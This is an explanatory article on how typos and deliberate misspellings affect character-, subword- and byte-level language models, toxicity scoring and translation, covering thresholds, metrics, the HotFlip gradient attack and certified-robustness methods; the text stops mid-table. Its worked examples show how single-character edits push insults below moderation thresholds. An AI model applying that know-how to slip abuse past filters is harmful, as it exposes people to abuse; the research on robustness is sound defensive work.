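# How typos and deliberate misspellings affect character-level language models and content moderation

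## How models read text and how moderation systems use them

A character-level language model is a neural network that takes in text one letter, digit, space or punctuation mark at a time. Most language models take in whole words or pieces of words. Researchers turned to single characters partly because they hoped such models would cope with misspellings, since a misspelled word keeps most of its letters. Misspellings are a nuisance in translation, and some people also use them to evade content moderation. Websites run comments through automatic detectors, which can miss a deliberately misspelled insult that readers still understand.

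### Words, word pieces, characters and bytes

Neural networks calculate with numbers, so a program first splits a text into units and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. An insult such as "idiot" may be misspelled as "idiiot", with an extra letter.

A word-level model has a fixed list of words, which probably includes "idiot" but almost certainly not "idiiot". *ByT5* (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard approach, which is to map every unlisted word to the same "unknown" symbol. The model then cannot distinguish a disguised insult from a rare surname or a misspelling of "tomorrow".

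A subword model has a list of word pieces instead. Byte-pair encoding, the most common way of making the list, starts from single characters, finds the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a large body of text, joins them into a new unit, and repeats. To read a new text, the program applies the same joins in the same order. Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues (2021), in *Between words and characters*, trace the method to a 1994 compression algorithm that translation researchers adopted in 2016. Frequent words tend to stay whole, while rare ones tend to be split. "Idiot" may well be a single unit, while "idiiot" might be split into "id", "ii" and "ot", which have little to do with insults. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that editing one character disrupts the sequence of units far more than deleting an entire word does, because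 the program has to split the word containing that character again.

A character-level model reads text as individual characters, so the misspelling "idiiot" contains only letters already in its vocabulary. A byte-level model reads bytes, the numbers computers use to store text. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte and most other characters take several. There are only 256 byte values, so the model needs no "unknown" symbol in any language.

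| Input unit | "idiot" | "idiiot" |
|---|---|---|
| Word | idiot | the "unknown" symbol |
| Subword (one possible split) | idiot | id, ii, ot |
| Character | i, d, i, o, t | i, d, i, i, o, t |
| Byte | 105, 100, 105, 111, 116 | 105, 100, 105, 105, 111, 116 |

Some models use characters less directly. Many older abuse detectors count character n-grams, which are runs of n characters. The three-letter runs in "idiot" are "idi", "dio" and "iot". Two of them survive in "idiiot", so a detector that has learned a weight for each run can still use those two. Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested another design, the charCNN, in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*. The charCNN keeps word boundaries and computes each word's embedding from its letters. Both designs count as character-level models because their features come from single characters.

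### Why researchers turned to characters

Lee, Cho and Hofmann (2016), in *Fully Character-Level Neural Machine Translation without Explicit Segmentation*, built a character-level model mainly to handle rare words, not misspellings. Word-level systems translate rare words badly, and languages such as Czech, Finnish and Turkish have many of them because a noun or verb takes many endings and each form needs its own vocabulary entry. A larger vocabulary helps, but training and translation then take more computation. The 2016 model needed about 300 symbols, compared with about 24,000 for the subword baseline. It translated German and Czech into English better than the baseline did, and Finnish and Russian about equally well.

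In *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) built a classifier on an alphabet of 70 characters. They suggested that working with characters could have the added benefit that misspellings and emoticons "may be naturally learnt".

The case for character-based methods looked stronger in abuse detection, where disguised words are part of the problem. *Neural Character-based Composition Models for Abuse Detection* (2018) includes "w0m3n" and "banislam" among its examples. In their survey of the field, *Tackling Online Abuse* (2019), Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova write that character n-grams tolerate spelling variation, while hand-made word lists are vulnerable to spelling errors.

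Character-level models have to process longer sequences. Lee and colleagues found that sentences are six times longer in characters for German, Czech and Russian, and eight times longer for Finnish. The computation required by the attention mechanism, the part of a network that relates each unit to the others, grows with the square of the length.

Subword models have kept their lead partly for this reason. In *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026) trained byte-level models of 1.7 billion parameters and added back the features of subword input one at a time. The clearest gains came from processing four times as much text with the same computation and from marking where subwords begin and end. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that all leading large language models still read subwords as of December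 2025. Its method may make byte-level models easier to build, since it converts a finished subword model into a byte-level one for less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget.

### From a score to a decision

Moderation systems use byte-level models through Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that gives each comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, describe it as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity, although Jigsaw will close it at the end of 2026.

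In *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably make someone leave the discussion. Its Perspective API also scores narrower attributes such as insult, threat and profanity.

In December 2021 Jigsaw launched a byte-level model for ten new languages and made no change to the languages it already served, including English. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the model. The network first turns each byte into an embedding. At every position it then computes a weighted sum of blocks of one, two, three and four bytes. The result resembles a word piece, but the network learns the grouping during training instead of using a fixed list. It then halves the sequence length, passes the sequence through the layers of an ordinary Transformer (the design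 behind most current language models), and reduces the output to one number.

Jigsaw intends this score as a probability, not a measure of severity. A score of 0.9 means a high chance that a reader would find the comment toxic, so a mild insult that nearly everyone recognises can score higher than a vicious one in unusual words. The settings of the forum program Discourse nevertheless describe a score of 1 as "extremely toxic". *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that only half of the participants agreed that content was toxic when Perspective rated it 90% likely to be. OpenAI warns against treating the scores from its moderation service as probabilities, according to documentation that a user quotes in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, so the same score from two detectors may not mean the same thing.

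Sites choose a threshold above which they act on a score. Discourse suggests about 0.85 for warning people as they write, and a value above 0.9 for flagging only highly toxic posts to moderators. Coral, which makes comment software for news sites, set its default at 0.8. ThemeHouse's *Google Perspective Integration Options*, a guide to a forum add-on, lists the possible consequences as a notice to the writer, a place in the moderators' queue, or an outright block. In early documentation, Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, advised against automated moderation because the models made too many errors. It proposed using scores to help human moderators choose what to review.

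Suppose a site removes comments that score 0.9 or higher, sends those between 0.7 and 0.9 to a moderator, and leaves the rest up. If adding a letter to an insult lowers its score from 0.93 to 0.65, the comment stays up unreviewed. If the score falls from 0.99 to 0.91 instead, the site still removes the comment, and a fall from 0.91 to 0.89 sends it to a moderator. The average drop in score is therefore a poor guide to how many comments escape moderation unless one also knows the thresholds and how many comments score close to them.

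A toxic comment that scores below the threshold is a false negative, and a harmless comment that scores above it is a false positive. If a site lowers the threshold to catch more misspelled toxic comments, it will also wrongly flag more harmless ones.

### Measuring the damage

Recall is the share of toxic comments that a detector catches. If it flags 80 out of 100, recall is 0.80, and if it flags 50 of the same comments after somebody has misspelled them, recall has dropped to 0.50. On its own the measure rewards a detector that flags everything. Researchers therefore pair it with precision, the share of flagged comments that really are toxic, and combine the two as

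F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A detector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 of 0.72.

Both figures depend on the threshold, but AUC-ROC does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 0.9 means the toxic comment scores higher in nine pairs out of ten, and 1 means it always does. Because AUC-ROC doesn't depend on the threshold, it is useful for comparing models but less useful for judging a service in use. If misspelling cut every score by a third, for toxic and harmless comments alike, the order of the scores and the AUC-ROC would stay the same, but a site with its threshold at 0.9 would no longer remove anything.

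Translation needs a different measure because a sentence has many acceptable translations. BLEU compares the machine's output with a human translation by counting the runs of one to four words they share, and lowers the score if the output is too short. Scores are usually given from 0 to 100. If the human wrote "the cat sat on the mat" and the machine produced "the cat sat on a mat", five of the machine's six words and three of its five word pairs match.

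### Slips, simulated slips and disguises

Synthetic noise consists of errors that a program inserts by rule. Belinkov and Bisk's programs swapped neighbouring letters ("nosie" for "noise"), hit an adjacent key ("noide"), or scrambled the letters of a word. Such errors are easy to produce, and a researcher can set their number exactly. Natural noise consists of unintentional errors collected from real writing. Belinkov and Bisk took theirs from Wikipedia's edit histories and language learners' writing. A deliberate misspelling is a change to spelling, spacing or punctuation intended to get text past a filter while keeping it readable to people.

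Results for one kind of misspelling may not hold for another. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the natural German errors in their data and found that roughly a third were phonetic, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third were missing letters. The programs they used to generate artificial errors did not imitate either type.

The difference between keyboard typos and natural errors affected translation quality. A French-to-English model trained on keyboard typos scored 39 BLEU on text with keyboard typos but only 17 on text with natural errors. A model trained on natural errors scored 36 on text with natural errors and 7 on text with keyboard typos. Although the individual natural errors were realistic, the test text contained far more of them than most people's writing does, because the program replaced every word for which the collection held an error, between 40% and 51%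 of the text.

Deliberate misspellings differ from typos in which words they affect. A typo can land on any word, and most words in a comment do not determine whether it is toxic. A person dodging a filter changes the word that does, and can try again if the first attempt fails. A detector might well tolerate ordinary typos and still miss disguised insults. Researchers often simulate these disguises. Lees and colleagues randomly replaced letters with lookalikes, at rates of up to 50%, and cautioned that they had not meant to reproduce the mix of disguises that people really use.

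Tests also vary in how much the tester knows about the model. In a black-box test, the tester sees only the model's output, and can submit a text, read the score, change a letter and submit it again. A white-box test also uses the model's internal parameters, which a program can use to estimate which letter change would most increase the model's error. White-box tests come closer to the worst case, while black-box tests are closer to what an ordinary user could do and are the only kind outsiders can run when a company keeps its model private.

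The most direct evidence of how a misspelling affects a system comes from matched pairs, in which the tester scores the same text with and without the alteration and keeps everything else the same. Edit distance measures the size of the alteration as the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one version into the other. Changing "idiot" to "idiiot" has an edit distance of 1. Swapping two different neighbouring letters counts as 2, though it looks like a single slip.

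### Brittle compared with what

Belinkov and Bisk call character-based translation models "very brittle", meaning that small changes to the input ruin the output. They compare the models with human readers. They gave a scrambled German sentence to a native speaker who did not know the internet joke it came from. The speaker translated it without trouble, but the character-level system of Lee and colleagues produced nonsense. One question is therefore whether character-level models fail on text that people read easily.

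Another question is whether character-level models fail more than models that read words or word pieces when all of them face the same edits. Comparing models with people cannot answer this, and the published findings conflict. Xue and colleagues found their byte-level models significantly more robust to noise than subword models of the same size. However, Mielke and colleagues cite a review of character-level translation systems that found no better robustness to unfamiliar kinds of text, and a later study of noisy user-written text that reached the same conclusion. The comparison is difficult partly because models seldom differ only in their input units. Xue and colleagues matched the number of parameters, but their byte-level models were pretrained on about a quarter as much text, and their encoders, the part of the network that reads the input, had more layers.

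## Why one changed character can change a model's output

People correct most misspellings as they read, often without noticing. A neural network calculates its output from features of the text, such as runs of letters or word pieces. A one-character misspelling can change only a few of these features or all of them, depending on where it falls and how the model divides the text.

### What is left of a misspelled word

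A detector that counts three-character runs finds five in "idiot" when the word has a space at each end (written here as "_"): "_id", "idi", "dio", "iot" and "ot_". Adding an extra "i" in the middle removes only "dio". A full stop after "id" removes "idi" and "dio", the two runs that cross that point. Swapping the second "i" with the "o" leaves only "_id", because the other four runs all contain at least one of the moved letters. Putting a space between all the letters removes all five runs.

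Suppose a simple detector adds 1 for each of the five runs it finds, subtracts 2.5, and converts the total t into a toxicity score of 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

| Spelling | Edit distance from "idiot" | Runs kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 0 | 5 | 0.92 |
| idiiot | 1 | 4 | 0.82 |
| id.iot | 1 | 3 | 0.62 |
| idoit | 2 | 1 | 0.18 |
| i d i o t | 4 | 0 | 0.08 |

If a site removes comments at 0.9 and sends those above 0.7 to a moderator, the comment with the doubled letter gets reviewed and those with the other misspellings stay up. A real detector would do better on any misspelling in its training data, since it could learn weights for new runs such as "doi". Swapping two letters lowers the score more here than adding one because it breaks more runs of three characters. In the middle of a long word, an insertion usually breaks two runs, a replacement three, and a swap four.

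Neural models learn their own patterns instead of counting fixed runs of characters. The charCNN that Belinkov and Bisk tested has 1,000 filters, each six characters wide. It represents every character by 25 numbers, so each filter has 150 weights. Each filter slides along the word, and at each position the network multiplies the weights by the numbers for the six characters the filter covers, adds the results and maps the total to a value between −1 and 1. Max-pooling then keeps only each filter's highest value. This leaves 1,000 numbers for the word, each measuring how well the word's best-matching stretch fits one filter's pattern.

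With a single boundary mark at each end, "idiot" fills only two six-character windows, "_idiot" and "idiot_". All four misspellings break both, so a filter tuned to either one can find only a partial match:

- In "idiiot", the best window agrees with each original in four positions out of six.
- In "id.iot", the best window agrees with "idiot_" in four positions but with "_idiot" in only three.
- In "idoit", the best window agrees with each original in four positions. The swap, so damaging to three-character runs, is no worse here than the doubled letter.
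- The charCNN treats "i d i o t" as five one-letter words, so no filter ever covers two of the letters together. A model without word boundaries can look across the spaces, but six characters then take in only three letters.

These counts are a rough guide, because a wrong character can also lower a filter's total. Belinkov and Bisk expected keyboard typos to be easier to handle than scrambled words, since most of the word stays intact, but noted that the new character often disrupts the templates a system has learned.

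Max-pooling gives long words some protection. "Congratulations" has twelve windows, and replacing its middle letter changes six of them. A filter whose highest value came from one of the other six may still produce the same output. In a short word like "idiot", replacing the middle letter changes every window.

Max-pooling can also make a misspelled word resemble a different one. This happens when a new window fits another filter better than anything in the original word did, because the network passes on the higher value. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) gives examples from a network with filters of the same width. After "local" became "loral", the words with the most similar representations were "moral" and "coral". For "taln", a misspelling of "talk", the most similar words included "tall" and "tale". The paper lists only examples in which the original word was not among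 the five nearest, so they show that this happens but not how often.

They argue from this that character-level models are more likely to make errors after a small edit. A word-level model maps every unlisted string to "unknown", while a character-level model places each string somewhere among the real words. The argument is plausible, since mistaking a string for the wrong word may cause more errors than treating it as unknown, but they did not test it by giving both kinds of model the same edits.

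### How one letter changes several word pieces

A subword model has a different weakness, which is that a misspelling can change how it splits a word into units. Suppose its list of joins contains, in this order, i+i, i+d, o+t, i+ot and id+iot. Applied to "idiot", the joins produce "id", then "ot", then "iot", and then the whole word. In "idiiot", the first join makes "ii", which leaves no single "i" to join with "ot", so the result is "id", "ii", "ot". In "idoit", the "o" and "t" are no longer next to each other, so the result is "id", "o", "i", "t".

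One changed character therefore replaces a single unit with three or four, whereas deleting the word would remove only one. The model looks up the embeddings for "id" and "ot", which it learned from other words that contain them, instead of the embedding it learned for "idiot". Later layers can still recover the insult from the pieces, but only if the training data included that sequence or enough others like it.

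Tao and colleagues tested nine sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers so that programs can compare meanings, and 18 large language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They replaced characters at random, or removed whole words at the same rate, and measured the edit distance between the clean and noisy sequences of units. Replacing characters produced 4 to 10 times the edit distance that removing words did.

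Part of that ratio comes from applying the same percentage to characters and words. Replacing 10% of characters puts at least one error in about 41% of five-letter words, four times as many words as deleting 10% of them affects. The gap per edit is smaller. Changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 units, while deleting one word altered 1.0 to 1.7.

Tao and colleagues compared how fast the embedding models got worse by fitting the curve e^(−kε) to the share of performance remaining at noise rate ε. A larger k means a faster decline.

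| Nine embedding models | Words removed | Characters replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rate k | 1.41 to 1.57 | 5.68 to 8.70 |
| Performance kept at 10% noise | 87–89% | 51–63% |
| Spread between models | 2.2% | 14.2% |

Tao and colleagues attribute the wide spread in models' curves under character noise to tokenizers, the programs that split text into units, because different tokenizers split the same misspelling differently. Among models that shared a tokenizer, the spread (the standard deviation of the curves divided by their mean) fell to 5.6% in one group and 8.6% in another. Such models often share much of their design as well, so this comparison alone cannot establish the cause.

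A more direct test used CANINE, a network that reads single characters and so has no word pieces to break. Tao and colleagues gave it the same further training as three subword networks. With 10% of characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its clean performance on a sentence-similarity test, while the subword networks kept between 49% and 55%. Missing words affected all four networks about equally. The test included only one character-level network, and its original training differed from that of the others.

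In the large language models, character noise also changed the predictions for the next unit of text more than word removal did. The predictions of the two largest of the 18 models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, changed the most. A changed prediction isn't always worse, because more typos really are more likely after a text full of typos.

An edit's effect depends on more than the number of units it changes. Tao and colleagues compared word edits and character edits that disturbed the sequence of units equally, and found that the word edits moved an embedding model's representation about three times as far. A misspelled word still contains some clues to its meaning, which are lost when the word is removed.

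A single typo can change a small model's output. In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) trained subword models with 124 million parameters and tested them on 110 pairs of prompts that differed by one single-character typo. With ordinary embeddings, the model's top prediction stayed the same in 47.3% of pairs. When Shravan calculated each subword's embedding from its bytes, so that similar spellings had similar embeddings, the figure rose to 55.5%, a difference of about nine pairs. Even with these embeddings, a typo could still break a word into different subwords.

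### How many misspellings there are

One obvious remedy is to train the model on misspelled words. With 26 lower-case letters, "idiot" has 285 variants that are one slip away:

- 5 with a letter missing.
- 125 with a letter replaced (5 positions, 25 other letters).
- 151 with a letter added. There are 6 places to add one of 26 letters, which makes 156, but adding a letter before or after its twin gives the same string, and this happens 5 times.
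- 4 with two neighbouring letters swapped.

A word of n letters with no double letters has 52n + 25 one-slip misspellings. Allowing two slips gives tens of thousands for "idiot", and digits, punctuation, spaces and lookalike letters from other alphabets add many more.

A comment of 20 five-letter words has 5,700 variants with one slip in one word, so including every variant would expand a training set of 100,000 such comments to 570 million. If each word can either contain one slip or be spelled correctly, the comment has 286^20 versions, or about 10^49.

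*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter rule that keeps the first and last letters of each word in place and allows at most one typo between them. Even so, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible versions. Counting the correct spellings, "the" and "was" have 78 versions each, "movie" has 182 and "miserable" has 390, and multiplying these gives the total. Checking them all at a thousand versions a second would take five days.

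In practice, researchers train on a small sample of the possible misspellings. Jones and colleagues added four randomly misspelled copies of each training example for BERT, a widely used subword model. Averaged over six language-understanding tasks, the retrained model was right on 83.1% of clean texts. When a program searched for harmful typos, accuracy fell to 12.2%, only a little better than the 6.6% of a BERT model without the extra training. Four random copies cover almost none of the possible misspellings, so the search can still find harmful ones that were not in the training data.

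### Why a searched edit does more harm than a random one

Suppose 3 of the 285 variants of a word change a detector's decision. A random typo has about a 1% chance of being one of them, and 20 random attempts have about a 19% chance of including at least one. A program that checks all 285 always finds one. A test with random typos therefore measures average damage, while a search comes closer to measuring the worst case. Someone who tries another spelling after seeing a comment blocked will usually do better than random typos but worse than a full search.

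The search does not have to try every variant if it can use the model's internal parameters. HotFlip (Ebrahimi et al.) estimates the effect of every possible replacement at once. It treats the text as a grid with a row for each position and a column for each character of the alphabet, with a 1 where a character occurs and a 0 elsewhere. The model's loss measures how wrong its output is. HotFlip works backwards through the network to compute the gradient, which gives, for each cell, how fast the loss would rise if that cell's value rose.

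Replacing character a with character b at position j changes one cell from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The estimated change in the loss is therefore

ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂x(j,b) − ∂J/∂x(j,a).

If the gradient of the loss is −0.2 for the current letter and 0.9 for another letter in the same position, replacing the current letter with the other should raise the loss by about 1.1. HotFlip picks the replacement with the largest estimated increase. It treats an inserted or deleted letter as a series of replacements, because every later letter in the word shifts by one position.

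The estimate is first-order, so it assumes that the loss keeps changing at the rate measured at the starting point. But replacing a letter is a discrete change, and the rate may vary between the old letter and the new one. HotFlip therefore recalculates the gradient after each edit and keeps several promising combinations of edits. With ten combinations and five edits, it needs about 50 forward and 50 backward runs of the model. Trying every replacement at each step instead would take 260,000 forward runs for a 200-character text, even with an alphabet of only 26 letters.

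Ebrahimi and colleagues tried the method on a character-level classifier that sorts news items into four topics. They limited the search to changing at most 10% of the characters and ruled out edits that produced another word in the vocabulary. The method fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the items, even when they counted only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. An attacker that tried random character changes and could see only the classifier's output succeeded less often.

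In one case, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto's centenary changed a classifier's label from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%. The classifier's confidence in the original label was already low, and changing a single letter was not usually enough. The search for changes that would cause an error altered about one character in 24, on average, to produce a wrong label with at least 50% confidence.

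People had little difficulty with the altered items. The median accuracy of crowd workers was 87.5% on clean items and 85.7% on altered ones.

The same estimate works on other networks, including translation models. Training the news classifier on HotFlip's edits made it harder to fool, but the search still succeeded 69% of the time.

### Proving that no edit changes the decision

A successful attack proves that a harmful edit exists. If the attack fails, such an edit may still exist, and a better search might have found it. A certificate with radius r proves that no edit within distance r of a text x changes the model's decision. In notation, f(x′) = f(x) for every text x′ within edit distance r of x, where f(x) is the decision on x.

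Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski explain in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) that certificates are sound but not complete. A certificate guarantees that no edit within the certified distance changes the model's decision on a text, but a decision without a certificate may also be safe. A certified decision can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of texts whose classification is both correct and certified. Robust accuracy, the share of texts that stay correctly classified under every allowed edit, is no lower than certified accuracy and no higher than accuracy under attack.

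Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, measured both limits on character-level classifiers. Levenshtein distance is edit distance as defined earlier, so a swap counts as two edits. For single edits they also found the exact answer by trying every variant, of which a text in the news-topics data had up to 85,686. These are their results for the version of each classifier with the best clean accuracy:

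| Texts | Edits allowed | Clean accuracy | Under attack (upper limit) | Exact | Certified (lower limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 1 | 74.8% | 62.2% | 62.1% | 38.8% |
| News topics | 2 | 74.8% | 46.5% | too slow | 13.9% |
| Film reviews | 1 | 70.0% | 48.8% | 48.8% | 14.6% |
| Film reviews | 2 | 70.0% | 30.7% | too slow | 0.7% |
| Fake news | 1 | 100.0% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 85.3% |
| Fake news | 2 | 100.0% | 76.0% | too slow | 68.7% |

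For single edits, the attack comes within about 0.1 points of the exact answer, so most of the gap comes from certificates that are too conservative. The fake-news results come from only 50 articles, which are much longer than the other texts. Longer texts were easier to certify in the news and review data too, probably because one character matters less in a long text. Many comments are short, so they would be harder to certify.

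Abad Rocamora and colleagues calculate a limit, G, on how far one character edit can move the margin, the gap between the scores of the top class and the runner-up. They find G by multiplying together the limits for each layer of the model. A decision with margin m then withstands at least m/G edits, rounded down. If the margin is 2.3 and G is 1, two edits cannot change the decision. The calculation takes under a hundredth of a second for a news item, while trying every one-edit variant takes up to 29 seconds.

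A classifier trained in the ordinary way reacts so strongly to single characters that the method can't certify any of its predictions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore keep the limit on this reaction at 1 during training, which reduces accuracy. In one comparison on film reviews, accuracy on unaltered text fell from 87.2% to 66.6%, while always choosing the same class would score 55.7%. The method doesn't cover Transformers, which have no finite limit of this kind, or subword tokenizers. The experiments used classifiers with a single convolutional layer.

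Jones and colleagues get a guarantee for BERT by changing its input. Their system, RobEn, replaces each word with a code before BERT reads it. Words that can turn into the same typo, such as "at" and "aunt", which can both become "aut", tend to share a code. This step removes many typos. For 66% of the texts in one set of film reviews, every allowed misspelling produced the same sequence of codes. Nearly all the other texts had few enough possible sequences to check every one.

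With up to one typo allowed in every word, RobEn classified an average of 71.3% of texts correctly no matter which typos were made, and this figure is exact rather than a lower limit. Accuracy on text without typos fell from 86.2% to 76.1%, partly because the codes merge words that differ in meaning. For example, deleting one letter turns "moron" into "moon", so a code that no typo could change would have to be the same for both words, but a toxicity detector needs to tell them apart. The guarantee covers "idiiot" and "idoit" but not "id.iot" or "i d i o t", because RobEn's rule allows added letters but not added punctuation or spaces.

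Another approach deletes words at random. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced the idea and applied it to malware detection, and *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to text with several possible classes. *CERT-ED* makes thousands of copies of a text, deletes each word in each copy with probability p, classifies what is left of each copy, and takes a vote.

Suppose someone replaces r words, and each word is deleted from a copy with probability p. All the replaced words are then missing from a share p^r of the copies, so the change has no effect on those copies. It can therefore affect at most a share 1 − p^r of the votes. Those votes could move from the winner to the runner-up, so the decision is safe if the winner leads by at least 2(1 − p^r). With a lead of 90 percentage points, deleting 80% of words protects against two replaced words, and deleting 90% protects against five.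 The same limit applies to added and removed words.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on five collections of texts, where it lowered accuracy on unaltered text by 0.2 to 5.2 points. The median text was safe against two changed words in the news-topic and film-review collections, six in the spam collection and one of the two unreliable-news collections, and eight in the other. They used 1,000 copies of the text for each decision and 4,000 more for its certificate, which holds with 95% confidence.

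These certificates count edits by word, so "idiiot", "id.iot" and "idoit" each count as one edit, however many letters have changed. "I d i o t" counts as five, because it replaces one word and adds four. *CluCERT* (2025), a method for large language models, counts only replaced words, so its certificates do not cover a word broken up by spaces.

None of the five collections consists of abusive comments, and random deletion may work badly on those. If one word in a ten-word comment is an insult and the program deletes 80% of words, the insult is missing from four copies in five. Unless the other words also indicate abuse, the vote will classify the comment as harmless even when nothing is misspelled. Huang and colleagues saw their largest loss of accuracy on film reviews, and suggest that a review's verdict can depend on a single word such as "not".

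*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same team, varies the deletion rate with the length of the text. It reports that the median certificate covered up to 30 orders of magnitude more altered texts, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. That gain probably amounts to only four or five words, because each extra word in the CERT-ED results multiplied the number of covered texts by roughly a million or more.

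Running a model thousands of times for every comment would take a busy site a lot of computing. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace most of those runs with a quick check, calibrated beforehand by running the full method on a few hundred examples. In their image tests, the total fell from 2,000 runs to 51. On news topics, the full method certified 89.3% of texts against one inserted word, and the quick check approved 70.7%. Against three inserted words, the figures were 61.8% and 23.9%.

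The quick check gives a weaker guarantee, which is that on average at most 5% of inputs will pass even though an edit has changed the decision. The rate may be higher for some kinds of text. The guarantee also holds only if attackers who can alter a text cannot influence which kinds of text arrive, and people who write abusive comments can do both.

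## Experiments on translation models

Many researchers came to see neural translation as highly sensitive to misspellings after Belinkov and Bisk tested three systems in 2017. Large models released since then translate misspelled text far better than those three did.

### Three systems and five kinds of error

The three systems translated into English and differed in how they read the source text. Char2char, which Lee and colleagues built, reads and writes single characters. The charCNN computes an embedding for each source word from its letters and writes whole words. Nematus, a toolkit used for several top entries in translation competitions, works with subwords.

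Belinkov and Bisk trained the charCNN on TED talk transcripts, with 235,000 sentences for French, 210,000 for German and 122,000 for Czech. For char2char and Nematus, they used German and Czech models that other teams had already trained. All the test texts also came from TED talks, which favoured the charCNN.

Their programs added four kinds of synthetic noise to the source text:

- A swap exchanged two neighbouring letters in each word of four or more letters, leaving the first and last letters in place.
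- A middle scramble shuffled all the letters between the first and the last.
- A full scramble shuffled every letter of every word.
- A keyboard typo replaced one letter in each word with a neighbouring key.

The natural errors came from lists of words with their recorded misspellings. The French list covered 65,156 words and came from Wikipedia edits, most of which corrected accents, verb endings or words that sound alike. The German list had 1,344 words, from Wikipedia and language learners, and the Czech list had 6,036, from essays by non-native speakers. Words had between two and three misspellings on average, and a program replaced each occurrence of a listed word with one of its misspellings, picked at random.

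These are the BLEU scores for models trained on clean text:

| Model | Clean | Natural errors | Keyboard typo | Swap | Middle scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, charCNN | 42.54 | 17.42 | 8.26 | 10.52 | 9.71 | 1.71 |
| German, charCNN | 34.79 | 14.02 | 6.40 | 9.25 | 8.37 | 1.02 |
| German, char2char | 29.97 | 12.68 | 2.96 | 5.68 | 5.46 | 0.28 |
| German, Nematus | 34.22 | 10.68 | 0.61 | 3.39 | 5.16 | 0.29 |

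The French charCNN kept 19% of its score with keyboard typos, which affected every word, and 41% with natural errors, which affected only 41% of the words. The scores therefore aren't evidence that natural errors are milder.

Nematus, the subword system, did worse than the character-based models on most of the synthetic noise, although the paper's opening lines call them brittle. With keyboard typos in German, Nematus scored 0.61, compared with 6.40 for the charCNN and 2.96 for char2char. In both German and Czech, it had the lowest score on swaps, middle scrambles and keyboard typos. The charCNN's training on TED talks may explain part of its lead, but char2char had no such advantage. Nematus did score highest on natural errors in Czech, at 11.88 against 11.42 for char2char and 10.20 for the charCNN, but it also had the highest score on clean text.

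A native speaker had translated the scrambled German sentence without trouble, but the systems failed on it in different ways. Nematus copied most of it untranslated, char2char repeated a phrase about Cambridge, and the charCNN produced English about crude oil and recycling. A reader who doesn't know German can easily spot untranslated words but may not realise that a readable sentence is wrong.

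### What a few misspellings do

People rarely misspell every word. Belinkov and Bisk also varied the share of German words they altered, and found that even small amounts of noise substantially reduced the translation quality of char2char and Nematus.

In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) measured translation quality at several rates of misspelling. They added natural errors to TED talks and translated them with a Transformer that, like the charCNN, computes its word embeddings from characters. On German, the model scored 34.2 BLEU on clean text, 32.7 with 2.4% of words misspelled, 27.9 with 9.7%, and 12.5 with 39.4%. Across German, French and Czech, each extra 1% of misspelled words lowered the score by 0.4 to 0.7 points.

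Michel and Neubig (2018) estimated that about 2.2% of the English words in *MTNT*, a collection of Reddit comments with professional translations, were misspelled. At that rate, this model would lose roughly 1 to 1.5 points. The very low scores in the table above therefore describe text far more damaged than an ordinary comment. Even when the average loss is small, though, a single misspelling in a sentence's most important word can ruin its translation.

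### Spell checkers, averaged letters and training on errors

Belinkov and Bisk tried three remedies. They began with Google's spell checker, accepting its first suggestion for each error it found, and gave the corrected text to Google Translate.

| Google Translate | Clean | Natural errors | Errors after spell checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
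| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

The checker recovered about a third of the loss in German and less than a fifth in French. In Czech it made translation slightly worse. For Czech words, it often offered a long list of possible forms, and the right one depended on the grammar of the sentence.

Another remedy was to represent each word by the average of its letters' embeddings. Since an average ignores order, "noise" and "iones" get the same representation, and scrambling can't affect the translation. The French model with averaged letters scored 34.26 on both clean and scrambled text, while the ordinary charCNN scored 42.54 on clean text and 1.71 on fully scrambled text. But the averaged model scored 4.27 with keyboard typos and 12.58 with natural errors, both lower than the charCNN's scores. In Czech it scored 3.73 on clean text.

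Training on misspelled text worked best. Belinkov and Bisk replaced the charCNN's training text with a misspelled copy, and for mixtures picked one kind of noise at random for each sentence. The German results were as follows:

| Training text | Clean | Full scramble | Keyboard typo | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.79 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
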